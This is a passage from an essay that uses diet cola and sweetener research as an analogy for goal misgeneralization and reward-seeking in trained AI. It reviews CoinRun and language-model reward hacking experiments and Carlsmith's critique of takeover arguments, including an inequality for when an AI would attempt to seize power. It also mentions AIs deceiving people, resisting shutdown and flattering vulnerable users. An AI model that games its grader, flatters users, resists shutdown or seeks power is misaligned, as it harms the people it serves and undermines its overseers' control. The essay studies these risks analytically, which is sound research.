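Berridge and Terry Robinson call this second effect "wanting", in quotation marks, or incentive salience. It is the pull that a food, or a sign of food, exerts on an animal. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that it need not be pleasant or involve a conscious goal. Berridge and Robinson use it to explain addiction. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine were pleasure and repeated drug use made the dopamine system more sensitive, addicts should enjoy their drug more and be able to take less of it, but no one thinks this happens.

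The self-stimulating rats may have kept pressing the lever because each pulse made it more attractive, without giving them any pleasure. We cannot determine from the lever presses alone whether the pulses were pleasurable.

Edmund Rolls does not accept a sharp split between wanting and liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that this explains both why an animal works for a reward and how it feels on getting it. He treats incentive salience as a conditioned tendency to approach things linked with reward, which can influence deliberate action but is not the same as having a goal. If he is right, wanting and liking may diverge in a rat drawn to a lever but usually go together in a person deciding what to buy.

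On either view, dopamine could explain why the sight of a can attracts a cola drinker without being what she wants. If Berridge is right about what dopamine does, someone who sought dopamine for its own sake would be seeking a stronger urge to drink cola, and would not necessarily enjoy the cola more.

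## Human experiments, surveys and case reports on what sweetener users want

Unlike mice, people usually know whether a drink contains sugar and can say why they chose it, so researchers can ask them what they taste, expect and intend. However, the instruments used on people are less precise than those used on mice. Most of the brain studies use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to where neurons are active and does not measure dopamine. A "midbrain response" in these studies is a change in blood oxygen in a region that contains dopamine neurons along with many others.

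### Sugar and sweetener in the scanner

*Sucrose activates human taste pathways differently from artificial sweetener* (Frank, Oberndorfer et al., 2008) reports brain scans of twelve healthy women as they tasted either a 10% sugar solution, about as sugary as cola, or a matched sucralose solution. The women could not tell the two apart. Both solutions activated the main taste pathways, but sugar produced stronger responses in the striatum and in taste areas such as the anterior insula. For sugar but not sucralose, midbrain activity was related to how pleasant the women found the taste.

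The difference appeared during tasting, so it probably doesn't depend on the slow learning that leads mice to prefer glucose. It may come from the tongue, where sweeteners don't match sugar exactly, or from years of experience with sugar.

The taste areas seemed to communicate more strongly with each other after sucralose, and in Scientific American's *Artificial Sweeteners Confound the Brain; May Lead to Diet Disaster*, Frank also suggested that the sweetener activates the reward system without satisfying it, so the craving continues. A study of twelve people is too small to support this, and longer trials suggest otherwise. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* reports that in the year-long SWEET trial, people who used sweeteners did not come to like or want sweet foods more, while those who avoided sweeteners came to like sweet foods more.

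Results from later scans are mostly consistent with Frank's main result. According to the review *How Does Our Brain Process Sugars and Non-Nutritive Sweeteners Differently*, three studies of generally healthy people found larger responses to sugar during tasting, one found no difference, and none found the reverse. But Roberts, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis of fMRI Studies*, say that the imaging evidence on sugar and reward is conflicting and that most of the samples are small.

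People also prefer sugar in taste tests, but not by much. In *A Dissociation Between Recognition and Hedonic Value*, Delogu, Huddas and colleagues (2016) had people taste 14 commercial fizzy drinks. They preferred the sugared ones but could not identify them as sugared. The researchers suspect that metabolic effects outside awareness drive the preference, but the tasters also rated the sugared drinks as sweeter, which could explain it more simply. *Effect of Replacing Sugar with Non-Caloric Sweeteners in Beverages* found that people liked a soft drink more with sugar than with sweetener, but that the sweetener made no overall difference to liking once yoghurt drinks were included.

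The gap may also depend on the recipe. In *A low-calorie rebaudioside D–glucose–sodium sweetener matches sucrose in palatability and neural responses*, Nakamura, Takahashi and Ohkuri (2026) gave 28 adults a stevia sweetener mixed with a little glucose and salt. The mixture was intended to act on both the sweet receptor and the glucose transporter that mice use to recognise sugar. It matched sugar in liking and brain response. However, two of the three researchers work for the drinks company Suntory, and failing to find a difference among 28 people is weak evidence that there is none. If the result holds up, manufacturers could restore the reward that sweeteners lack while adding few calories.

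### Hunger and habit

The largest of these experiments examined what happens after people swallow a sweetener. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) gave 75 adults aged 18 to 35 three drinks on separate mornings after an overnight fast. One drink contained 75 grams of sugar, slightly more than in two cans of cola, another contained enough sucralose to taste equally sweet, and the third was water. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which drink was which.

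| Comparison | Difference in hunger (points on the rating scale) | Difference in blood flow to the lateral hypothalamus (relative change) |
|---|---|---|
| Sucralose minus sugar | 0.58 higher | 0.079 higher |
| Sucralose minus water | 0.09 lower, no reliable difference | 0.078 higher |

The hypothalamus helps regulate appetite, and more blood flow there tends to go with hunger. But people rated themselves about as hungry after sucralose as after water, so the ratings don't support the idea that sucralose makes people hungry. Only sugar reduced their hunger, as one would expect, since the sucralose drink contained no energy.

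The blood flow result is harder to interpret, because sucralose raised blood flow above the level for water without making anyone hungrier. The effect was also small, since the drink, weight, age, sex and ethnicity together accounted for only about 6% of the variation. It differed by weight, too. In people of healthy weight, sucralose and sugar affected the lateral hypothalamus differently, but in people with obesity the clear difference was between sucralose and water. *Obesity and Sex-Related Associations With Differential Effects of Sucralose vs Sucrose* (Yunker, Alves and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report from the same project, found that the effects of sucralose and sugar on reward areas' responses to food cues also varied with sex and obesity. Given this variation, there may be no typical response that writers on AI can cite.

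Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory study of sweetness preference*, compared 15 habitual sugar consumers with 15 habitual sweetener consumers. Each tasted three equally sweet solutions, with full sugar, half sugar or no sugar, once when hungry and once after a meal. Hunger made people in both groups like all the solutions more, and the increase was no larger for the ones with sugar.

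This is what the proxy reading predicts. A shortage of energy makes sweetness more attractive at the moment of tasting, whether or not the sweet taste comes with energy. However, the experiment was small, and each taste was only 10 millilitres (Dolan, 2026, *Hunger makes all sweetness more rewarding*). It could not show whether hungry people would come to favour sugar, as mice do, if they drank whole glasses of each.

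The two groups liked the drinks equally, but the sweetener consumers showed a stronger response in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control. Dolan suggests that years of diet drinks might train people to restrain themselves when they taste something sweet. An equally plausible explanation is that people who already watch what they eat choose diet drinks, which would fit the trade-off account. Inferring self-control from activity in this area is also shaky, because the area does many other things.

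Other comparisons of users with non-users have the same problem. In *Altered processing of sweet taste in the brain of diet soda drinkers*, Green and Murphy (2012) found that diet soda drinkers had a stronger midbrain response to sweet tastes. In *Amygdala response to sucrose consumption is inversely related to artificial sweetener use* (2012), a study of 26 people, the amygdala, an area involved in emotion and learning, responded less to sugar in those who used more sweetener. Sweeteners may have caused these differences, or people whose brains already respond this way may be more inclined to use them.

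### What a label does to the taste

In most of these experiments people did not know what they were drinking, but people who buy diet cola do, and knowing seems to affect how much they enjoy it.

Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor*, began with 99 young adults and two versions of a supermarket lemonade, one with sugar and one with sweetener. They wanted to change people's expectations without changing the taste, so they kept only people who could barely tell the lemonades apart, which left 27. Of these, 23 provided usable scans in the task most relevant here.

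In that task, each person saw a picture indicating whether sugar lemonade, diet lemonade or water was coming, and a pump then delivered just under a millilitre. The picture was wrong on half of the lemonade trials. People found the diet lemonade more pleasant when they thought it was sugar lemonade, and the sugar lemonade less pleasant when they thought it was diet. The two shifts added up to 14 points on a 100-point scale, an average of about 7 points per drink. Which lemonade people actually got made no overall difference to their ratings.

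The midbrain also responded more to diet lemonade when people expected sugar. Expectation had no corresponding effect on the response to sugar lemonade. In another task, where the pictures gave only the odds of each drink, expectation did not change reward areas' responses either. So the evidence for the midbrain effect is one comparison in 23 people.

The result is also not what we would expect if dopamine neurons simply signal whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. If sugar is the better drink, getting sweetener instead should disappoint people and reduce midbrain activity. But these people could not taste the difference, so perhaps they were not disappointed. Mainetto and colleagues suggest that the midbrain was responding to the value of the calories people thought they were getting.

 

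For people like these, then, believing that a drink is diet seems to take away some of the pleasure, though not all of it.

People who buy diet drinks read the label, and most would presumably be annoyed to learn that a café had been serving them ordinary cola, however good it tasted. Their annoyance makes sense if they care about what is in the drink as well as how it tastes. If believing that a drink contains sugar makes it more pleasant, someone who cared only about pleasure or reward should want to be fooled. She could ask a friend to pour her diet cola and tell her it was ordinary cola.

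The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about such people because none of them took part. Mainetto and colleagues excluded dieters and anyone who did not drink sugary drinks. Someone who has drunk diet cola for twenty years may expect it to taste better than regular cola, so a sugar label might make her enjoy it less.

### What people say they want

*How Sweet It Is* (2017) reports that over 40% of adults say they consume low-calorie sweeteners daily. Most surveys of why people use sweeteners find some mixture of taste and weight.

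One of the more useful surveys covers people who had good reason to think about calories. Catenacci and colleagues (2014), in *Low/no calorie sweetened beverage consumption in the National Weight Control Registry*, questioned 434 people who had lost at least 13.6 kg and kept it off for more than a year. Of these, 53% regularly drank low- or no-calorie sweetened drinks and only 10% regularly drank sugared ones. They gave these main reasons for choosing the sweetened diet drinks:

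| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Taste | 54% |
| To satisfy thirst | 40% |
| Part of a routine | 27% |
| To reduce calories | 22% |
| To go with meals | 21% |

Surprisingly few mentioned calories, even though 78% of those who drank diet drinks thought the drinks helped them control their energy intake. They may have decided against sugared drinks long ago. Someone who stopped buying ordinary cola years ago now chooses between diet cola and water, and might sensibly say she picks the cola for its taste. She might have said "calories" if the survey had asked why she doesn't drink ordinary cola. So the answer "taste" does not show that these people prefer the taste of diet drinks to that of sugared ones.

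About three in four Americans say they are trying to limit or avoid sugar, according to IFIC (2025), a food-information organisation. FoodNavigator-USA's *Sugar reduction hits a wall in the US* (2024) reports that, among people who had increased their use of sweeteners, 29% said they did so to lose or maintain weight, 25% were changing their eating or drinking habits, and 21% had heard that sweeteners were safe. Because these people's habits were changing, they may think about their reasons more than someone who has bought the same cola for years.

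People with diabetes have a more pressing reason to use sweeteners. Warshaw and Edelman (2021), in *Practical Strategies to Help Reduce Added Sugars Consumption*, explain that American Diabetes Association guidance recognises sweeteners as a way to cut added sugar and so help control blood glucose. A patient might choose diet cola for this reason, but the guidance doesn't show how many do.

Self-reports like these have well-known weaknesses. People choose from the answers on offer, prefer respectable ones, and may not know their own motives. Someone who ticks "taste" may want either the sweetness or the pleasure, and only a question like the imaginary pill could distinguish the two. But surveys are good evidence that many users have aims besides sweetness, such as losing weight, and the trade-off account depends only on this.

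### Does choosing the less rewarding drink show anything?

Together, the scans and surveys suggest an argument against the reward-seeking reading. Sugar is more rewarding than sweetener, yet many people who could have ordinary cola choose diet cola for their weight or health. Someone who sought only reward would not give up the more rewarding drink for those reasons.

Defenders of the reading can answer, as in the toy example, that the sacrifice may well bring more reward later, through a healthier or slimmer life. This reply is coherent, but it goes beyond what users say. A man who gives up sugar so that his suit will fit seems to want the suit to fit. To call him a reward-seeker, one has to suppose that he cares about the suit only because of the reward signal it will eventually bring him.

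To separate the two, suppose he could take a harmless drug that made him as satisfied with his body as losing the weight would, while he kept drinking sugar and gaining weight. A far-sighted reward-seeker should accept, as long as the weight didn't reduce his reward in other ways. Someone who wants to be thinner or to avoid diabetes has no reason to accept. I expect most dieters would refuse.

Another reply is that some users give up nothing, because they like diet cola better. Their choice isn't evidence about whether they would sacrifice reward for health. We can't determine how common such users are from the survey of people who had lost weight, and the tasting experiments show only that people prefer sugar on average. To support the argument, researchers would need to find people who prefer ordinary cola in a blind tasting, buy diet anyway, and give health or weight as the reason. They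 could do this by combining a tasting with a survey and a record of purchases.

The scans are the weakest part of the argument. A stronger response to sugar in the striatum does not establish that sugar produced more reward, and even if sugar did, the drinker might not know. Frank's twelve women could not tell sugar from sucralose, so none of them could have knowingly given up the extra brain response by choosing sucralose. The absence of a response is just as hard to interpret. Mainetto and colleagues note that sugar did not reliably activate the ventral striatum, a central part of the reward circuitry, in the scans that Roberts and colleagues pooled, yet no one concludes that people find sugar unrewarding. A large response to diet cola would not show that people drank it to get that response, since any drink they enjoyed for its taste might produce one.

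The argument is therefore strongest without the scans. Someone who knows she enjoys ordinary cola more but buys diet is not maximising her immediate enjoyment, though she could be a far-sighted reward-seeker.

### People who could stimulate their own brains

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, describes two men, one with narcolepsy and one with epilepsy, who could press buttons to send current to electrodes in different parts of their brains.

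The man with narcolepsy favoured a button connected to the septal region, one of the areas that Olds and Milner's rats had stimulated. He said that it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he pressed it so often because he was trying to reach one but never did. The man with epilepsy most often pressed a button connected to part of the thalamus, although it made him irritable and stimulation elsewhere felt better. He said that it made him almost recall a memory and that he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

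By their own accounts, one man was trying to reach orgasm and the other to recall a memory. Someone who only counted their presses might have concluded that both wanted stimulation for its own sake, and that the second man got the most pleasure from having his thalamus stimulated.

*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a case much closer to wireheading. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She began stimulating herself throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the current stronger. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back.

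The woman with the electrode altered her device to get more of the sensation and neglected other parts of her life, while a typical diet cola drinker has changed what she drinks to suit her other aims. But even this woman did not simply want as much stimulation as possible. She asked her family to take the device away so that she could not get the stimulation when she later demanded it.

These cases show that people can become compulsive users of brain stimulation once they have it. They are weak evidence of how common this would be, because the patients were few and ill, their doctors chose where to place the electrodes, and what the patients felt may have depended partly on what they had been told to expect. Like Olds's rats, these patients had not chosen an electrode in order to get reward.

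### Reward as evidence of value

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has argued that people do not aim at their reward signals at all. In the slides for a talk, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from a standard model of learning:

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s), \qquad V_{\text{new}}(s) = V_{\text{old}}(s) + \delta$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward a learner expects from situation $s$ onwards, $r$ is the reward that arrives, and $s'$ is the next situation. The error $\delta$ is the outcome minus the expectation. In the earlier toy example, someone used to ordinary cola might expect 8 units from a can. If the can is diet, yields 5 units and no further reward follows, $\delta$ is $5 - 8 = -3$, and she expects 5 next time.

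In the usual version of this theory, the learner both learns from $r$ and tries to get it. De Font-Reaulx thinks that people learn from one thing and pursue another. If $r$ consisted of inborn signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury, and people aimed to maximise it, science and love would be worth pursuing only as means of triggering those signals. The best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them, yet people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

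A defender of reward-seeking could accept the first consequence, that scientists are really after reward signals, because a claim can be unflattering and still true. The point about resistance is stronger, but people might resist the button because they expect it to reduce their reward in the long run. The woman in Portenoy's report is a useful case because she herself wanted to limit the stimulation. However, her compulsive use had also come to bring her attacks of anxiety, so she too may have been thinking of future discomfort.

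One could instead define reward as achieving whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children do well. De Font-Reaulx objects that this leaves no explanation of how people acquire such goals, because learning a goal would already require something to aim at. Also, if reward includes everything a person wants, a diet cola drinker who wants to lose weight is seeking reward by definition, and the reward-seeking reading no longer disagrees with the other two accounts.

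His own proposal is that reward signals are evidence. A person uses the light reaching her eyes to judge how far away an object is, but she is interested in the object, not in the signal from her retina. Similarly, he suggests, the mind uses reward signals as evidence about what it actually pursues, a quantity he calls basic value. Basic value is whatever plays this role in a person's motivation, and it need not correspond to any real value in the world. A signal produced by an electrode would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knew its source could discount it.

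People can also revise their estimates by reasoning. In his example, someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. A diet cola label can have the opposite effect by removing a reason not to drink the cola. Combined with the lemonade experiment, this suggests that the same label might make a drink slightly less pleasant and still make people more willing to buy it. That is hard to explain if they care only about how rewarding the next mouthful will be.

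Diet cola also raises a difficulty for the proposal. If sweetness is evidence of energy, someone who has read the label should discount it, yet people still enjoy the drink. Perhaps knowing the truth does not cancel the signal, just as two lines in an illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. Or perhaps the drinker's mind treats a sweet taste as valuable, whatever it once indicated. De Font-Reaulx allows for the first possibility in an appendix, noting that learning can fail to reach the right values when the signal systematically misleads. His example is a learner for whom healthy eating is what matters and sugar provides the signal.

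## What the proxy reading implies for trained AI

The misled learner in de Font-Reaulx's example could also be a computer program. If the proxy reading is a good guide to such programs, training should strengthen a goal that happened to coincide with reward, and the program should keep pursuing that goal competently when new options separate it from reward. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The proxy reading also predicts that the program will not seek its reward signal.

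| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training strengthens a goal that coincided with reward | Where the two differ, the system follows the goal | Where they differ, it does what earned reward |
| New options separate goal and reward | The system meets such options in use | The two stay together wherever people use the system |
| The system pursues the goal competently | It gets past obstacles to reach the goal | It flounders or acts at random |
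| It takes no interest in its reward signal | It passes up an easy way to raise the signal | It abandons the goal to raise the signal |

We can't test the first step by watching the system in training, because both goals would produce the same behaviour there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows formally that training under it may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. The result doesn't establish how often this happens.

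Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the failure by comparing behaviour in two sets of situations. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $R'$ the proxy, $E$ the training situations and $E'$ the new ones. Write $\pi$ for what the system does and $\pi^{R}$ for what a maximiser of $R$ would do. The system misgeneralizes if

$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}.$$

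For a forager, $R$ might be energy, $R'$ sweetness and $E$ the foods of the past. Diet cola belongs to $E'$.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In the best known, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

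The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from dying less often. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

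To test whether the agent had learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. In 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The estimate was highest just before the wall, a place the agent ran through without stopping.

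This is the closest the experiment comes to testing the fourth step. An agent that sought its own predicted reward would have stayed by the wall. But the critic does not choose the moves, and the agent could not change its reward and had no concept of it. Its indifference to reward, like a hummingbird's indifference to dopamine, doesn't show what a system that understood its own training would do.

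Another of the team's games resembles the sweetener case more closely. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Keys had been worth pursuing in training because they were scarce, as sugar once was. Sometimes the agent even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory, which looked like keys but couldn't open chests, much as sucralose tastes like sugar but provides no calories.

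### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these results to language models and begun to ask whether anyone can predict which proxy a system will learn.

The nearest equivalent of CoinRun for language models is in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). The correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to pursue that position instead of the correct answer. Its behaviour also shifted on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. The model presumably had some concept of a right answer before this training began, so having that concept did not guarantee that training would teach it to pursue right answers.

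A variant of this experiment could test the fourth step by telling the model that today's grader gives full marks for option C, whatever the question. A model that just goes for position A would still answer A, while one that seeks reward would switch to C. A model that switched might only be treating the statement as an instruction, so the test would need a version in which the user asks for the correct answer.

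Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs that included a new colour and new shapes. Nobody had specified in training how the agents should choose between objects, yet their preferences were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score for each agent was enough to predict the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

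To predict these preferences, Brown and Young describe an object by a list of features $\phi$ and use a matrix $S$ for how readily the network learns each feature. In their model, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a goal $\phi$ values some other object $\phi'$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{\top} \phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^{2}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shape has weight 2 and colour has weight 1, and that the network doesn't confuse features. After training on a black cross, the agent values a red cross at $4/(4+1) = 0.8$ of the original goal and a black ring at $1/5 = 0.2$. Someone who knew the weights could predict that the agent would choose the red cross over the black ring. A model of this kind, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

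This supports Falk Lieder's view, in the argument over ice cream, that people can foresee some failures of this sort. But experiments are needed to find how much weight an agent gives each feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two results were opposite even though the networks and mazes were similar. Brown and Young also used one kind of network, one kind of task and a single run for each training sequence, a setup very different from a commercial language model.

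Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced the failure in a small language model. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected Alice's behaviour, which included refusing those labelled B.

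Their mathematical model makes the reason plain. If policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the mixture and earns average reward $r_i$ in training, and $\bar r$ is the average over the whole mixture, the adjustable number $\eta_i$ behind its weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Whether training favours a policy depends only on the reward it earns in training, so its behaviour anywhere else has no effect. Similarly, the energy content of diet cola had no effect on whether selection favoured a sweet tooth before diet cola existed. The set-up is artificial, as the researchers stress, and refusing to answer is hardly a goal. The set-up shows that good training results and bad generalization can occur together, not that they usually do.

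### How far the human case transfers

Developers adjust a model's weights directly, while selection acts only on genes. This difference is central to Pope's objection, but it does not prevent models from learning proxies. Langosco's team adjusted the CoinRun agent's weights directly, using exactly the reward they intended, and the agent still learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

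Developers can choose the training data, which weakens the analogy more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Selection could not mix sucralose into the diet of early humans, although brazzein may have been a natural experiment of that kind.

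The remedy depends on someone knowing what to vary. The original 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to rely less on that foresight, by training agents more on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score. Its checks also bear on the third step, since most low-scoring agents could still pursue a proxy. In the game with keys and chests, some carried more keys than there were chests to open.

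Developers can also retrain a system after they find a fault, but retraining doesn't always erase what the system learned earlier. Brown and Young's agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that mostly refused questions labelled with any year after 2024. Training on questions from 2025 fixed that year, and training on 2026 fixed the next, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The researchers had not included any policy that answered 2027 questions, so training had none to select. Still, a developer who saw steady improvement each year would have had no warning that the model would fail on the next year's questions.

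If a fault appears only after deployment, choosing better data cannot prevent it unless someone guessed the relevant feature beforehand. Retraining can still repair it if people notice the fault before it does serious damage and the system does not resist. A chatbot that flatters its users meets these conditions fairly well, but an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to ignore its developers would not.

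Some faults blamed on proxies should be visible earlier than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In its example of misspecification, feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at giving correct answers. The flattery that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also misspecification, since by their own account training often rewarded it. Developers could have found it by looking at what they were rewarding, whereas inspecting the CoinRun reward would not have revealed a problem.

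Carlsmith adds that evolution and AI training differ in the concepts they can work with. Selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns what helpfulness and honesty are from human writing before developers start to shape its motives, so training can tie its motives directly to those concepts. The book explains taste buds partly by saying that a concept of nutrition would have been too hard for genes to build. Carlsmith's point answers that part, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding the fault first. But Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and the model that learned to answer A is a small example.

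### Carlsmith's critique of the book

Carlsmith, a philosopher, accepts much of the book's argument. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, though he says he was speaking only for himself. He thinks it plausible that current methods produce AIs with strange motives. He also accepts that if an AI pushed the whole future as hard as it could towards slightly wrong values, the result would be worth almost nothing to people. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from strange motives to catastrophe.

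He argues that an AI's motives have to be exactly right only if developers mean to let it optimize the world without correction. They could aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. These motives apply to actions, and he thinks they can tolerate more error. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Strange motives guarantee some odd behaviour somewhere, but the second AI is dangerous only if it actually meets a situation where the two concepts differ in a way that leads it to seek power.

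He compares the task to recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph. Image classifiers do this well enough to be useful, though they make mistakes no person would. Producing the most catlike image possible is harder, because the search finds whatever is wrong with the classifier's concept of a cat. Similarly, a forager who uses sweetness to tell ripe fruit from unripe will mostly do well, but a company that looks for the most appealing product its chemists can devise is much more likely to find something people like for no good nutritional reason.

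Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's circumstances to change drastically, because greater intelligence would keep giving it new options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to limit the change. They could increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If the system could not tell which tasks were in the sample, the dangerous ones would not look new to it.

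He also thinks people should learn from AI's good behaviour as well as its bad. When he wrote, he had seen AIs deceive people or resist shutdown, but mostly for goals humans could recognize, such as finishing a task. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue for a truly alien goal.

If a system has learned a proxy and is not behaving well strategically, its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is some evidence that the proxy still tracks what people want. One reader replied that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because a system that maximises reward will behave well for as long as its developers can control it. That is true of a reward-seeking system, but the proxy reading does not assume one. The CoinRun agent, for example, did not behave well in training in order to run right later.

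The same reader made a better objection, that an AI may not deeply internalize rules against bad actions. People follow norms partly because they find approval, and even the thought of being a good person, rewarding. An AI that learned mainly to get results might treat a rule as an obstacle and look for the nearest route that the rule doesn't forbid. Carlsmith had raised this problem himself and doesn't claim to have solved it. He also worries about giving such rules the right weight, since an AI that cares too little about a rule will break it when the stakes are high, and one that cares too much will be useless.

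In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he expects some of an AI's values to look roughly right in training but to be best satisfied, outside training, by something very different from what its designers hoped for, not by a near miss. If he is right, Carlsmith's honest and schmonest AIs are unrealistically similar. The experiments can't show how different real proxies will be, because in each of them the researchers chose the proxy or the range of objects.

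### When a strange proxy is dangerous

A taste for sucralose is a strange product of natural selection, but it does little harm, and the CoinRun agent does no harm by jumping at its wall. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could be worse than an incapable one, because it can use its abilities to bring about very bad situations. It can do this only if such situations are within its reach.

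Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI would try to take power: how much it wants what the power would bring, how content it is with its best permitted option, how reluctant it is to use the means available, and how much it minds failing. He does not put them into a formula, but a rough one helps. Let $g$ be the value to the AI of succeeding, $p$ its chance of success, $f$ the cost of failure, $i$ its reluctance and $s$ the value of its best permitted option. It makes the attempt if

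$$p\,g - (1-p)\,f - i > s.$$

With the invented values $g = 12$, $f = 20$, $i = 5$ and $s = 10$, and an even chance of success, the left side is $6 - 10 - 5 = -9$, so the AI keeps to what it is permitted to do. If success is certain, the left side rises to 7, which is still below $s$. If the AI also finds a route that it hardly minds using, so that $i$ falls to 1, the left side is 11 and it makes the attempt.

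Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so more resources will always be worth something to it. According to Carlsmith, this gives the AI a reason to take over but does not show that this reason outweighs its reasons not to, unless it could take over with almost no effort or risk. A vastly superhuman AI with many ways to take over might be in that position, but the less powerful systems that he hopes will help with alignment research would not.

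The inequality has no term for how strange the AI's goal is. An AI with perfect long-term values would face the same choice, and Carlsmith thinks the usual argument implies that it would take over too. A strange goal makes the outcome worse for people if the AI succeeds, but whether it tries depends on how much more it could get by taking power. A diet cola drinker has very little to gain from power because she can have nearly all the sweetness she wants for the price of a can.

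A proxy can do smaller harms without any of this. If someone who is losing touch with reality asks a chatbot with an urge to flatter whether his delusions are true, it can hurt him by saying yes. It can do so without ambition or a plan, as long as he trusts it and the pleasing answer is bad for him.

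## What the reward-seeking reading implies for trained AI

The reward-seeking reading predicts that trained AI will resemble a chatbot that flatters people to get a high score. Such a chatbot would stop once it learned that flattery no longer raised the score, whereas one with an urge to flatter would continue, at least until further training changed it. A reward-seeking system should keep track of how it is graded, change its behaviour when the grading changes, and prefer a direct route to the score over doing the task.

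Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models can do all of this, since they read about training and reward before anyone rewards them.

As long as the grader rewards only what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that shares the developers' aims. This makes the usual remedy for proxies less useful. Moving the coin around exposes an agent that has only learned to run to the right, but a reward-seeker will go wherever the coin is, because reaching it earns points. The reward-seeker behaves differently from a model that shares the developers' aims only when the grading is flawed or absent, or when the reward-seeker is mistaken about the grading.

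### Carlsmith's classes of motive

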